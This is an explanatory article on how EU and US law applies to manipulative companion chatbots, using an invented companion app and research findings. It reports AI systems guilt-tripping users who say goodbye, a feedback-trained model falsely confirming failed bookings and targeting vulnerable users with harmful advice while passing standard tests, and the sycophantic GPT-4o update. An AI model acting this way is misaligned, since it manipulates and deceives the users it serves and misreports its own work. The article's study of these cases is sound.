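# Legal prohibitions on manipulative AI design and companion chatbot safeguards

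## What the laws mean by manipulation, design and intent

A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.ai, is a program that offers its user a continuing, human-like social relationship, for example as a friend or romantic partner. Since 2025, two kinds of specific legal rule have applied to these products. One forbids companies to build or run software that manipulates people, and the other requires safeguards specifically for companion chatbots, such as reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Much of this law borrows its language from older rules about people who deceive or pressure others, generally knowingly. But a chatbot can pick up manipulative behaviour in training without anyone having asked for it. The main difficulty in applying these laws is deciding whether a legal test that refers to purpose or intent can cover that behaviour.

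In the European Union, the AI Act bans certain manipulative systems. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Radel-Cormann's *Prohibited AI practices* (2025), and the penalties since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. It is enforced mainly by national market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that already polices product safety. The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to use dark patterns, which are interface designs that deceive users or push them into choices they would not otherwise make. National coordinators enforce it, together with the European Commission for the largest platforms. Consumer authorities and courts in each member state apply the older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. In the United States, the companion chatbot laws are state laws. New York's attorney general enforces that state's law, while California's law lets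 injured users sue under it themselves. Ordinary consumer protection law also applies, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general, as does product liability law, under which injured people bring the claims.

### Manipulation and its neighbours

Suppose a user tells a companion chatbot at midnight that it is time to log off. If the chatbot replies that tomorrow is a holiday and the story they are writing together is nearly finished, that is persuasion, because it openly offers reasons the user can weigh. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) treats persuasion as generally unproblematic because it respects the person's capacity to reason. A false claim that logging off will erase the account would be deception, an attempt to make the user believe something untrue. A threat to send the user's private messages to her employer would be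 coercion, because it leaves her no acceptable alternative.

Now suppose the chatbot replies that it will be all alone tonight and had thought she cared. This is manipulation, which is influence that works by bypassing a person's ability to decide for themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction between influence without someone's full awareness or understanding and honest argument that leaves them with beliefs they authentically endorse. Deception and manipulation overlap. A chatbot's claim to be lonely is presumably false as well as manipulative, and Gabriel and colleagues allow that deception may just be a special case of manipulation.

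Defining manipulation as whatever lies between persuasion and coercion is too broad. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) repeats the counterexample of dressing up for a job interview, which is neither rational argument nor force but which hardly anyone would call manipulation. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) uses a more specific definition, taken from Marijn Sax's study of commercial health apps. It has four conditions, all of which must hold: the manipulator acts intentionally, acts covertly, aims to further their own ends, and exploits a vulnerability in the other person.

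The midnight guilt trip fits two of the conditions well enough. Longer sessions serve the company's ends, and the vulnerability may be loneliness or the awkwardness of walking out on someone. The covertness condition fits less well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists guilt trips among its examples of manipulation but notes that they are hard to miss. Some philosophers answer that a guilt trip is still covert because the target feels the pressure but does not see the motive behind it. That answer works for people, but applying it to a chatbot assumes the chatbot has a motive, so it depends on the condition about intention.

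The intent condition is hard to apply because it is unclear whether the intention must be the model's or the company's. The model has no wishes in the ordinary sense. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) offers a weaker notion, on which a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The paper says that this does not excuse the designers and that there is no agreed way to measure such intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) nonetheless proposes reading the Act's word "purposefully" along these lines, partly to separate a systematic pattern from a chance remark. The company may have wanted only long sessions and good ratings, and never have thought about making users feel guilty. In that case the manipulation is unintended, meaning that the model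 learned it in training although no developer asked for it.

Some philosophers define manipulation broadly enough to include such cases. Carroll and colleagues mention Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to reach it. Klenk prefers to define manipulation by indifference, so that influence is manipulative, roughly, when whoever exerts it does not care whether it shows the other person good reasons. Either view seems a better fit for a company that rewards long conversations without looking at what makes them long.

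The European Commission's 2021 draft of the ban covered only systems that used their techniques "in order to" distort behaviour, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that few vendors would admit to such an intention. The final text, as quoted by the law blog Inside Privacy, also covers techniques that merely have that effect, but it includes the word "purposefully". Commentators disagree about whose purpose this means. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) interprets the wording as attributing strategy to the AI system itself, while *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) interprets it as referring to human intent.

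### How training can reward a guilt trip

A chatbot starts out as a model that predicts text. Developers then shape its behaviour, largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for answers people rate highly. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model produces replies to a prompt, and developers score them with a set of reward signals. They then adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers don't have to write the high-scoring replies themselves or know why they scored well.

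An engagement objective is a training or product target that rewards longer, more frequent or better-rated use. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes an early example, in which using signals from real conversations to select engaging replies raised user retention for a small language model by over 30%.

Meta has done this on a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Training cannot optimise engagement directly, because no formula connects a change in the model to the minutes a person spends, so the team trained other models to predict signs of engagement. One predicted which of two replies human annotators would find more engaging, and its scores guided the reinforcement learning. Others predicted what real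 users would do next. The team used two of these predictions, whether the user would carry on within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up, to help select the replies for training the next version. In week-long comparisons, seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement, by as much as 19.4% on the measure of depth.

None of this amounts to manipulation. The team also assessed safety, and people talk longer with a funnier chatbot too. But a reply that keeps a user typing by making her feel guilty gets the same reward for continuing the conversation as one she enjoyed, and training then makes such replies more common. Carroll and colleagues warn that feedback such as approval, clicks or watch time can reward manipulation in this way, and that models also imitate the manipulation in human writing. They also caution that an incentive to manipulate is not proof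 that the system acts on it.

The timing of these signals makes the problem worse. *Position* (2026) argues that they favour whatever feels supportive in the moment, while companies rarely measure longer-run outcomes. A user may give a thumbs-up seconds after a reply, but if they then sleep badly, that probably never reaches the training data.

### An invented companion app

In this invented example, a firm offers a companion app to users in the European Union and the United States, some of them minors. Its worldwide turnover is 600 million euros a year, and European fines can rise with turnover. The firm trained the app's model on user ratings and session length. When a user says goodbye, about 30% of the time the app tries to make them feel guilty or tempts them to stay, for example by promising a secret. No one asked for this behavior. In version A, nobody noticed it before release. In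 version B, a tester noticed it and warned the firm, which released the app anyway.

The 30% is realistic. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found manipulative replies to 37% of 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps. Version B has a rough parallel in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The training had included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the trial users liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company began a full rollback within days. The tester in version B was more specific than OpenAI's testers and pointed to the goodbyes.

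In law, "design" usually suggests a button, a default setting or the shape of a machine. In this example, the firm chose to reward session length, but no designer wrote the manipulative farewell, which De Freitas and colleagues call a "conversational dark pattern". Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that in product liability, a deliberate choice to induce certain forms of reliance can substitute for proof that the maker meant harm. Rewarding session length comes close to such a choice, though a defence lawyer would argue, with some justification, that wanting people to stay is very different from wanting them to feel guilty about leaving.

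### Three kinds of legal test

An intent test is met only if someone meant to manipulate or meant to cause the result. Theft also requires intent, so a person who takes a stranger's umbrella believing it is her own has not stolen it.

Under an effect test, the legality of a practice depends on what it does or is likely to do, regardless of anyone's intent. A grocer whose scale reads heavy overcharges his customers even if he doesn't know it is faulty, and a strict weights-and-measures rule can penalise him for it. The result also depends on which effect the statute names. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes harm in the process, which is damage to a person's ability to think a decision through, from harm in the outcome, such as lost money or an injury. On the paper's reading, the AI Act defines harmful manipulation mainly through outcomes. A guilt trip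 that wastes ten minutes of someone's time may cause harm in the process but very little in the outcome.

Under a foreseeability test, a firm is liable if it could reasonably have expected the result and did not take adequate steps to prevent it. For example, a café owner who mops the floor without putting out a warning sign may have to compensate a customer who slips, even though the owner did not want anyone to fall. Similarly, under American law on defective design, a product can be defective when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks.

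Intent has a broader meaning in law than in conversation. Gervais and Nay note that judges ordinarily infer it from conduct, and that American tort law treats a person as intending a harm if they knew with substantial certainty that it would follow. One case they cite, *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), concerned a five-year-old who moved a chair just as a woman was about to sit down. It did not matter whether he wanted to hurt her if he knew she was about to sit where the chair had been. Companies have no minds, so courts attribute to them what their employees know, and sometimes combine the knowledge of several employees.

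This doctrine helps the case against version B, because the tester's knowledge may count as the firm's, and with enough goodbyes it was practically certain that some users would get guilt-inducing replies. But the firm could be certain of the replies without being certain that they would cause harm. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, also ranks purpose above knowledge, so a statute that uses the word "purposefully" might require more than knowledge. The doctrine doesn't help against version A, because nobody knew about the replies.

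In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that courts and legislators close that gap by presuming that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do, and by holding the people who build and run them to reasonable care. In practice, this would turn an intent test into a foreseeability test. They argue that the law considers human speakers' intent largely to protect liberty, since people who fear punishment for an innocent mistake will keep quiet, whereas a program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. That seems right about the program but is less obviously right about the firm, which does have something to lose.

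That change would probably be decisive for version A. After De Freitas and colleagues published their findings in August 2025, a firm that trains a companion on session length and never checks how it handles goodbyes would struggle to argue that the result was unforeseeable.

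## Establishing what a chatbot does and how training produced it

Whichever test a law uses, someone first has to establish whether the app sends manipulative replies and how often, whether those replies change what users do, whether users end up worse off, and how the model came to write such replies. Proving one of these does not prove the others. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* uses "propensity" for how often a model behaves manipulatively and "efficacy" for how well this works on people. Either can be high while the other is low. For example, a chatbot could guilt-trip users at every goodbye without persuading any of them to stay.

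### How often the app does it

The most relevant evidence is the audit of six companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues. GPT-4o played the user in every conversation, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion before sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies to the farewells from each app. Two of the researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, including complaining that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something the user would miss, and claiming to be hurt.

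The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai, 13.5% on Chai and zero on Flourish. The study's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, so it covers 1,000 of the 1,200 replies. Including Flourish lowers the share to 31%. Flourish is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, and its result is useful to anyone bringing a case against a competitor because it suggests that a companion chatbot can let people leave without manipulating them. But the study tested only 200 Flourish replies, so the app's true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

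What the researchers counted as manipulative is open to dispute. The most common tactic, "premature exit", accounted for about a third of the manipulative replies. Their example is "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!", which some people would call friendly. Replies in which the character physically stops the user from leaving, for example by grabbing their arm, made up 13% and are harder to defend.

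The app can only reply manipulatively to a goodbye when someone says one, and many people just close the window. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 11.5% of conversations on Flourish and 23% of those on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Longer conversations were more likely to include one. If users of the invented companion app say goodbye about as often, and the app replies manipulatively to 30% of goodbyes, it does so in roughly 3% to 7% of all conversations.

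Benchmarks are a less expensive way to look for manipulation. *DarkBench* (2025) tested 14 models on 660 prompts covering six kinds of dark pattern, with another model judging the answers. A fixed set of prompts is useful for comparing versions of a model, but these prompts were written to provoke dark patterns, so a model's score doesn't measure how often ordinary users would encounter them. A companion chatbot's guilt trip also tends to depend on what came earlier in the conversation. *CogManip* (2026) tests for manipulation over several turns, which is closer to how people use these apps. For a case against a particular firm, a sample of conversations in which its own users say goodbye is better evidence than either benchmark.

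Suppose a regulator obtains 1,000 randomly chosen goodbyes from the invented app, and its reviewers flag 300 of the replies, or 30%, as manipulative. The standard error, which measures how much the rate varies from sample to sample, is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.45 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of plus or minus 2.8 points, so the true rate probably lies between 27.2% and 32.8%.

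That margin covers only random sampling error, not reviewers' mistakes. If the reviewers catch every manipulative reply but also wrongly flag one in ten innocent ones, then only about 222 of the 1,000 replies are manipulative, and the true rate is 22%. A clear written definition and a second reviewer working independently would therefore strengthen the case more than sampling another thousand goodbyes. The margin also assumes that the goodbyes are independent, so it should be wider if most of them came from a few dozen heavy users.

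Even if the 30% figure is accurate, it doesn't show how these replies are distributed among users. Every user could have a 30% chance of receiving one at each goodbye, or the app could send them every time to the loneliest 30% of users and never to anyone else. A regulator would want separate rates for minors and for heavy users.

### Whether it changes what people do

De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then told them to say goodbye. Each person randomly received either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then end the chat with a prominent button or stay for up to ten more minutes.

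On average, people who got the plain farewell stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. Those told that the chatbot wanted to say one more thing before they left stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Those who got the reply closest to a guilt trip, in which the chatbot claimed to exist solely for the user and begged them not to leave, stayed for 42 seconds and sent 0.93 messages.

The study assigned replies to people at random, so the replies caused the difference. The curiosity and anger people reported helped explain why they carried on, but enjoyment and guilt did not. Guilt may not have mattered because 15 minutes is too short to feel responsible for a chatbot. In a review of 250 conversations that had continued, three quarters of the people had repeated that they wanted to leave, and over 40% were being polite.

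This is good evidence that the replies work against a decision the user has just made, which distinguishes them from entertainment. The effect was small, at under a minute and a half of extra time, and the setting was artificial. Participants were paid, and they said goodbye because they were instructed to, not because they had somewhere to be. In a further experiment, with 1,160 people, it made no difference whether the chat before the goodbye had lasted five minutes or fifteen. Both chats were too short to show much about how the replies affect someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

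In a last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and said how they would react. The clingy and coercive replies made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The hook about one more thing did not, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. That hook kept people longest but was among the tactics least likely to put them off the app, so a regulator who relied on complaints would probably miss it.

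A firm usually has better evidence than this in its own A/B tests, which compare results from two versions of a product given to randomly chosen groups of users. Suppose the firm behind the invented app leaves the app unchanged for 10,000 users and gives another 10,000 a version whose goodbyes are always plain. When their subscriptions run out, 46% of the first group and 42% of the second renew. The standard error of this 4-point difference is √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 10,000 + 0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 10,000), or 0.70 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 2.6 to 5.4 points. The interval is well above zero, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference. The original goodbyes probably caused about 400 extra renewals among the 10,000 people who received them.

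The test cannot identify those 400 people, because nobody knows who would have renewed anyway. It also doesn't prove that guilt kept them. The plain version may have removed jokes and affection along with the guilt trips, and people may have missed the jokes and affection. A third group with warm but unmanipulative goodbyes would help to settle that. The statistics can't establish whether a change of 4 points amounts to material distortion, the AI Act's term for a substantial change in behaviour that undermines free choice, because that is a legal question.

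### What the persuasion experiments add

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of these, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. The AI systems shifted people's ratings 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions and had helped to choose the topics.

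The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. Unrestricted, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than coached debaters. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were poor at telling when a persuader was making things up.

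The last experiment used real money. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than people who had chatted about something else, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. The experiments' effects mostly faded. Among people from the policy experiments, an initial shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 five to ten months later. After four and a half months, there was no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

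This shows that a single sitting with a chatbot can change what people do. But the study does not prove that chatbots manipulate people, because arguing for a charity with facts is persuasion, while inventing the facts would be deception. The researchers also instructed the AI to persuade, so it is not evidence of behavior that a model picked up by accident.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could covertly influence its users' political views. They built a chatbot platform, which 3,160 people used as an ordinary assistant for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used the normal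 chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

The eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted it by 0.36, about ten times as much. If basic income had been on a ballot, those shifts would correspond to roughly 1 and 21 percentage points, and the smaller one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The covert effect was small partly because about 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Even among people the covert arguments did reach, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert group also found the chatbot slightly more biased than other users did and was less keen to keep using it.

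This experiment is weak evidence about companion apps, though a company accused of manipulation would want to cite it. The covert chatbot had to wait for a suitable topic, whereas a companion app can try to influence users whenever they say goodbye. Changing someone's mind about economic policy is also quite different from getting them to stay for another ten minutes. And the researchers kept their instructions restrained to avoid suspicion. The experiment does count against the common assumption that influence is stronger when people don't notice it. It also doesn't support the idea that small doses of influence add up, since weekly surveys showed no sign of a growing effect.

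### Whether it harms them

None of these experiments measured lasting harm, and De Freitas and colleagues leave the question of whether manipulative farewells damage mental health to future research. Harm is harder to measure than behaviour because it requires a comparison with something that didn't happen. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition on which an action harms a person only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. A user who stays up until two because of a guilt trip has lost sleep if she would otherwise have gone to bed, but it is less clear that she has lost anything if she would have spent the time scrolling through videos. Comparing her with how she was when she installed the app doesn't solve the problem, because she may have changed for other reasons.

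In the largest relevant trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. At the end, people who had used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, spent less time with other people and used the chatbot more compulsively. They were also more emotionally dependent on it, which in this study meant feeling that they needed the chatbot and being distressed without it. The association was strongest for dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness.

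That finding does not show that heavy use causes dependence, because the researchers did not randomise how much people used the chatbot. People who were becoming dependent may have used it more. Adjusting for participants' scores at the start helps, but it can't account for events during the study, such as a breakup in the second week. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT left people better or worse off overall. Average dependence was low at the start, at about 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

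The randomised part of the trial complicates the argument that engaging design is harmful. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. Yet among people who spent the same amount of time on it, those with the engaging voice were slightly less dependent by the end than those who typed. The voice itself affected how long people stayed, so this comparison isn't purely experimental, and the advantage faded with heavy use. Still, the result gives reason not to assume that longer sessions are harmful in themselves. An automated classifier flagged the engaging voice for ignoring users' boundaries in 14% of messages, against 3% for text, though the researchers suspect this may partly reflect voice chat cutting people off mid-sentence.

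ChatGPT is also a general assistant, not a companion app, and over 70% of the participants had never used one. Those who had were more dependent by the end, but they may have differed from the other participants from the start. In a case against the invented app, the trial would help show that dependence is a known risk among heavy users, but not that the app made any particular user dependent.

The firm's own A/B test can't fill this gap for severe harm. Suppose one user in 10,000 would have had a serious mental health crisis during the test anyway, and manipulative goodbyes double the risk. With 10,000 users in each group, the firm would expect about two cases in one group and one in the other, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A test large enough to measure renewals precisely can be much too small to detect rare, severe harm. Evidence of such harm usually has to come from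 individual cases, through chat logs, medical records and the testimony of people who knew the user. The allegations in recent lawsuits rest on the same kind of evidence.

More common harms are easier to study. The firm could ask both groups how they slept, how much they spent and whether they wished they had used the app less. If the firm measured only renewals, the lack of evidence of harm doesn't count for much in its favour.

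### Where the behaviour came from

An app might guilt-trip its users because someone instructed it to, because the model copied people who do this, or because training rewarded it. De Freitas and colleagues did not establish which of these explains their results. On several of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and Character.ai advertises characters that its users have created. A possessive reply on Character.ai might come more from another user's description of a jealous boyfriend than from anything the company rewarded in training.

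Carroll and colleagues propose looking for incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from what the system does, through the things it affects, to its reward. If a path runs through the user's feelings, the system has an incentive to influence those feelings. In the invented app, one path runs from the guilt trip through the user's guilt to a longer session. But the diagram can't show whether that incentive produced the behaviour.

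The cleanest way to test whether the reward for session length caused the guilt trips would be to retrain the model without it. If guilt trips fell from 30% of goodbyes to 5%, the reward would be the main cause. If they stayed at 30%, the cause would have to be something else, such as the other rewards, the data or the app's instructions. An outsider can't run this test without the firm's training data and code.

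*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a controlled version of the process. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, and used other language models to play its users. In each round, these simulated users rated the model's replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the model on those ratings. Nobody told the model to manipulate anyone. The conversations included therapy-style chats, travel bookings, advice about risky decisions and political questions.

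Within a few rounds of training, the model had learned harmful ways to please users. When its booking tool failed, it falsely confirmed bookings to users, who had no way to check. In the therapy chats, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal.

The researchers then made the therapy chats more realistic by having only some users reward bad advice. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from what they revealed about themselves. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else sensible advice. The model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter users and agree with them).

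Audits like the one of the invented app can therefore easily miss manipulation. If a model manipulates only 2% of users, a random sample of 1,000 conversations will contain about 20 with such users. A set of scripted conversations in which the user always sounds confident may contain none. Williams and colleagues suggest checking how the model behaves in the kind of conversations it was trained on, but only the developer can do that.

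Their attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little, even when these made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings. But in the booking chats, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. This is harder to detect than a lie, so a firm could honestly believe its filter had solved the problem.

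The researchers also had one of the trained models write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good. A court that looked for the model's intent in such text would find mostly good intentions, but Williams and colleagues caution that the text may not reflect what drives a model's behaviour.

The experiment's main weakness is that it used simulated users, which the researchers designed to sometimes give harmful replies better ratings. The researchers also concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The models were small by current standards, although the effect also appeared in a second family of models with up to 27 billion parameters. The experiment shows that rewarding approval can be enough to produce manipulation that nobody asked for, but how often this happens in commercial apps is still unknown.

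Other research has produced similar evidence. Williams and colleagues describe work by Wen and others in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, report that misalignment can emerge when language models compete for an audience. The experiment by Velez and colleagues also provides slight evidence. In it, a reward model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer, scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than openly persuasive ones. If that is typical of reward models, training on people's preferences will tend to favour subtle pressure over obvious pressure.

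### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case in a commercial product is the sycophantic update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The company finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, so that night OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

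According to OpenAI, several changes, including the new reward for thumbs-up ratings, had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

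The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy, and its published guidelines for the model's behaviour discouraged it, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. The A/B test relied on signals such as thumbs ratings and how much people used the product. Those signals overlap with what training had just rewarded, so the new version's good results are not surprising.

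OpenAI's account is unusually frank, and it helps to show that a seemingly sensible reward can produce unwanted behaviour. It is less conclusive about the exact cause, since OpenAI called it an early assessment and said only that user feedback had likely amplified the problem. The company did not report testing this by retraining the model without the thumbs signal, and it did not measure whether the update harmed anyone. Since May 2025, it has been difficult for other companies to claim that nobody could have known what rewarding thumbs-up ratings might do.

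### Records that trace the origin

Most of what is publicly known about the GPT-4o update comes from OpenAI itself. In a dispute, a regulator or claimant would need to obtain similar information from a firm that may not want to share it. These are the records worth asking for:

- The reward design, meaning documents that set out what the firm rewarded in training and how heavily. This includes the instructions for human raters, which Nie and colleagues say they kept consistent from one version of Meta's social chatbots to the next. Instructions to prefer whichever reply makes the user want to stay would come close to asking for guilt trips.
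- The app's standing instructions and character descriptions. If one of them tells the companion to act hurt when the user leaves, then somebody did ask for the behaviour, and there is no need to blame training.
- A/B tests, together with the decisions that followed them. If the firm tried plain goodbyes, saw renewals fall by 4 points and went back to the old ones, it knew that they kept people subscribed and chose them partly for that reason.
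- Saved versions of the model and its training data, which allow an expert to work out when the behaviour first appeared and to repeat the firm's tests.
- User complaints. Their main value is in their dates, which show when the firm could have known. Few complaints don't mean few guilt trips, since people seldom object to the subtler tactics.
- Evaluation reports and testers' messages.

The last of these would distinguish the two versions of the invented app. In version B, they would include the tester's warning about the goodbyes, and probably some record of who read it and why the firm released the app anyway. In version A, the firm would have no evaluation of goodbyes to hand over. That absence would support the firm's claim that nobody knew about the guilt trips, but it would also be evidence that nobody looked for them.

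## Applying the European Union's ban on manipulative AI

Once a regulator has the firm's records, it has to match the facts to the wording of a particular law. Two bans in Article 5(1) of the AI Act might apply to the invented companion app. Point (a) covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, whoever the target is. Point (b) covers the exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Both apply only if the practice causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. This is usually the hardest part to prove for a companion app.

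The ban in point (a) applies only if all of these conditions are met. A company must place an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must deploy a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. This technique must have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have. The distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, treats this link as a separate condition.

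The most detailed official interpretation is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). They are not binding. Authoritative interpretation is left to the Court of Justice of the European Union, according to the Commission's 4 February 2025 announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). The Commission formally adopted the guidelines in July 2025, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), a summary by a University of Trento researcher. Passages quoted from the February version in a formal complaint are best checked against the adopted one first.

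In paragraph 57 of the February version of its guidelines, the European Commission asks authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the Act's highest fines. The fines are the more convincing reason, since serious interference with people's freedoms is normally a reason to protect them from it. A narrow reading helps the firm in doubtful cases. But in paragraph 93 the Commission also invokes the Act's aim of a high level of protection and asks authorities to count indirect and systemic harms as well as direct ones, so both sides in a dispute will be able to quote the guidelines.

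### Placing on the market and use

The firm meets this condition by placing the app on the market, which it does when it first supplies the app in the Union as part of its business. This applies even if users don't pay or the firm is based outside the Union. Under the AI Act, a provider places an AI system on the market and a deployer uses one professionally. The firm is both because it develops and runs the app.

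Training a model does not by itself break the ban, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before release. The Commission accepts that developers may experiment at that stage with techniques that could count as manipulative. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so it would not protect an A/B test on paying users. The Commission also expects companies to monitor a system and its updates after release. An app that was lawful at release can break the ban later if a retrained model has learned to guilt-trip users.

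Some apps let users write their own characters. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a user who writes a possessive character for fun has no obligations as a deployer. The exemption does not cover the company, which remains responsible for the system it supplies.

### The technique, and where persuasion ends

Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, for example through images shown too briefly to notice. A guilt trip in plain text isn't subliminal, but it could still be manipulative. The Commission defines manipulative techniques as those that are designed to, or objectively aim to, influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy and free choice. Guilt trips fit poorly with philosophical definitions that require manipulation to be covert, but this is less of a problem under the AI Act because recital 29, part of its explanatory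 preamble, extends the ban to influence that people notice but cannot control or resist.

A guilt trip that nobody asked the AI to produce may or may not count as "purposefully" manipulative. We can assume for now that it does, because the case might fail on the other conditions anyway.

Some of the app's replies may also be deceptive. In the Commission's interpretation, a deceptive technique presents false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing them in a way that undermines their autonomy. A reply that promises a secret to a user who is leaving fits this description quite well if there is no secret worth hearing. The Commission treats a visible notice that users are talking to a machine as reducing the risk of deception, but it accepts that people can sometimes be deceived despite the notice. For example, a user can know that her companion is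 a program and still believe that it has something to tell her.

The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. According to the Commission, persuasion is transparent, gives people relevant and accurate information, and helps them weigh it and choose freely. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. A chatbot's truthful reminder that tomorrow is a holiday would qualify, but a complaint about being left alone gives the user little information to weigh.

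The Commission's account of persuasion is very demanding if taken literally. The Commission describes persuasion as aligning the interests of both parties, and expects the persuader to explain the AI system's objectives and how it works. Few advertisements would meet this standard, but influence that falls short of it is not automatically illegal, because recital 29 states that common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not harmful manipulation in themselves. A lot of influence therefore meets neither the Commission's description of persuasion nor the definition of banned manipulation, probably including much of what companion apps do to keep people talking.

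Consent can also matter. In one of the Commission's examples, a language-learning program that uses subliminal techniques is not manipulative if it is open about them and users freely agree. A companion app could make a similar argument about a user who deliberately picks a clingy character from a menu, unlike the invented app's users, who never chose the guilt trips. Such a choice would help the company with that user, but wanting a clingy character in a story is not obviously the same as agreeing to have trouble logging off.

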